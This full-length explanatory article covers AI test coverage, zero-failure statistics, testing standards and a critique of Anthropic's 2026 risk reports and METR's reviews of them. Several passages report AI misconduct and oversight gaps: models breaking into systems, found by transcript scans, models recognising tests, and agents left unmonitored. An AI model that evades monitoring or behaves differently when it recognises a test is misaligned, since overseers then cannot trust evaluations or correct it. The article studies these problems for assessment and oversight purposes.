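The exclusions are worth reading closely, because a mistake in them would not show up in the coverage figure. An insurer who had paid out on invoice fraud would probably have immediately spotted the original model's mistaken rule about bank details.

The entry for the oracle is itself a zero-failure result. A check that catches all 60 of 60 planted errors could still miss about 5 per cent of such errors, and the possible miss rate is much higher with fewer known cases. Anthropic's widened search for break-ins by its own models could be checked against only four known cases. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this stage flagged. The scan found all four cases again and no others as serious. But finding four out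 of four rules out only detection rates below about 47 per cent, and even that assumes the four were typical of any incidents the scan might have missed.

The record of repaired failures helps because a final round with no failures doesn't show how many faults the developer fixed beforehand. A reader who knows how many faults the tester found, and when the tester found the last one, can judge whether testing stopped because failures had become rare or because time ran out.

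### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a specification for testing AI systems published in November 2025, has one clause on "Common test coverage measures" and another on "Specialist test coverage measures". Together they take up no more than three pages. According to its scope, the specification gives "requirements and guidance" on applying ISO/IEC's general software-testing standards to AI, and testers use a system's risks to identify suitable techniques. The scope does not set a percentage of combinations that a test suite must cover.

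The ISO/IEC specification includes content from two other standards in its requirements, one on test processes and one on test documentation. It does not list the companion standard on test design techniques among them, though its introduction recommends that standard as something testers can use for AI systems. A company that follows the specification should therefore have a documented process and test records, where the insurer could look for the items on the sheet. The insurer could not learn which factors or which *t* the tester chose just from the company's statement that it follows the specification. To check that statement, the insurer would also need the 34-page document, which ISO/IEC sells for 159 Swiss francs. Other parts of the series cover red teaming and generative systems that produce text from text prompts.

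ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, sets requirements for people, not systems. The April 2026 syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues has sections on coverage measures for neural networks, the reasons for a statistical approach, acceptance criteria, and whether data are representative, but none of its section headings refers to pairwise or combinatorial testing. Candidates need 29 of 44 points on a 40-question exam, and ISTQB will offer the English exam for the older syllabus until April 2027. If the insurer is told only that "certified testers checked the agent", it can infer something about the testers' training but not how many combinations they ran.

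### Checking Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes the most ambitious kind of claim, about the safety of its own models. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, it rated the risk of high-stakes sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". The August 2026 edition, which covers the period to 15 July, reframes this as the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, which is higher than the February rating.

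The August claim is close to a careful version of "the agent is safe". Anthropic names the harm, rates the risk in words and divides its case into eight claims that a critic can challenge separately. One of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", serves the same purpose as the list of factors in an input model, because the rest of the case covers only the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has thought of.

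Another of the eight claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic. It rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic words each line more weakly than the conclusion, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to support a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. If each independently had a one in four chance of missing a misaligned model, all four would miss it once in 256 times. But if one cause, such as a model recognising tests, could make all four fail, they would be little better than one. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

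Outsiders cannot easily fill in the sheet's entry for the version. The analysis centres on Mythos 5 and a system Anthropic calls "Model 2", which customers cannot match to a product. The conclusion does not extend to later models such as Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic did disclose failures. In February it listed real-time filters among its protections against help with biological weapons. In August it revealed that these filters had been off for eleven months on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic corrected the February report and added that other unknown problems now seemed more likely. That inference is sensible, because one gap in a list of protections is evidence about how much care went into the rest. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, highlights another disclosure,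 that unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. A monitor's detection rate doesn't apply to agents that aren't monitored, however accurate the monitor is.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

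Their doubt about the methods is more informative than their agreement. Suppose such methods rate the risk as low 95 per cent of the time when it is low, and 80 per cent of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should then raise the probability of low risk only from 50 to 54 per cent after a "low" rating. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable.

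In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the review, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. Even if all 15 real answers were negative and came from a random sample, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 18 per cent on the share of staff who thought otherwise. METR grades the information, the rigour of the analysis and its own agreement separately, so a reader can see when a conclusion is probably right but the published argument for it is poor.

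Outside reviewers also vary in how much evidence they can see and how much they can share. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. In November, METR had far better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time the public saw much less of the evidence. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR printed a table of the important evidence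 it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing.

### Whether to publish a percentage

The best argument for reporting coverage is that calculating it requires someone to write a list, which can expose omissions. While preparing a complete list of material to share with METR, an outside organization, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed, and they contained the fourth incident.

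Percentages can also be compared, provided that the list stays the same. If the email agent's tester shortens the suite and pairwise coverage falls from 100 to 92 per cent, the owner knows that the suite no longer covers 21 of the 273 pairs, and a program can print the missing pairs.

The first argument against publishing the coverage figure is that a tester can easily raise it without testing more. Suppose the 21 uncovered pairs are those in which the payment tool confirms orders it never recorded, which is awkward to simulate. Deleting that value from the input model leaves 252 pairs, all covered, and the figure returns to 100 per cent without any new tests. A more careful tester might notice that suppliers send attachments and add a factor with the values "none", "PDF" and "photograph", which creates 75 new pairs. A suite that covered all 273 original pairs without attachments now covers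 298 of 348, or 86 per cent, so the more careful tester reports a lower figure. If a manager rewards high coverage, even an honest tester may come to prefer short lists of factors and values. Neuron coverage is even easier to inflate, because harmless prompts can raise it more than successful attacks do.

Readers also tend to mistake a percentage for a more familiar quantity. Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent for awareness of testing in Mythos 5.2 is, as cheema explains, the share of audit transcripts that a judge model scored 6 or more on a scale from 1 to 10. It is not the share in which the model recognised a test, because a transcript in which the model recognised the test and carried on regardless would score between 2 and 5 and not be counted.

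These objections are strong reasons not to publish a percentage alone or set one as a target, but much weaker reasons not to measure coverage. The email agent's owner could remove most of the temptation by having someone other than the tester keep the list, and by finalising it before testing starts. The untested combinations should appear next to the percentage. "We did not test a payment tool that gives false confirmations" would be more useful to the insurer than "92 per cent".
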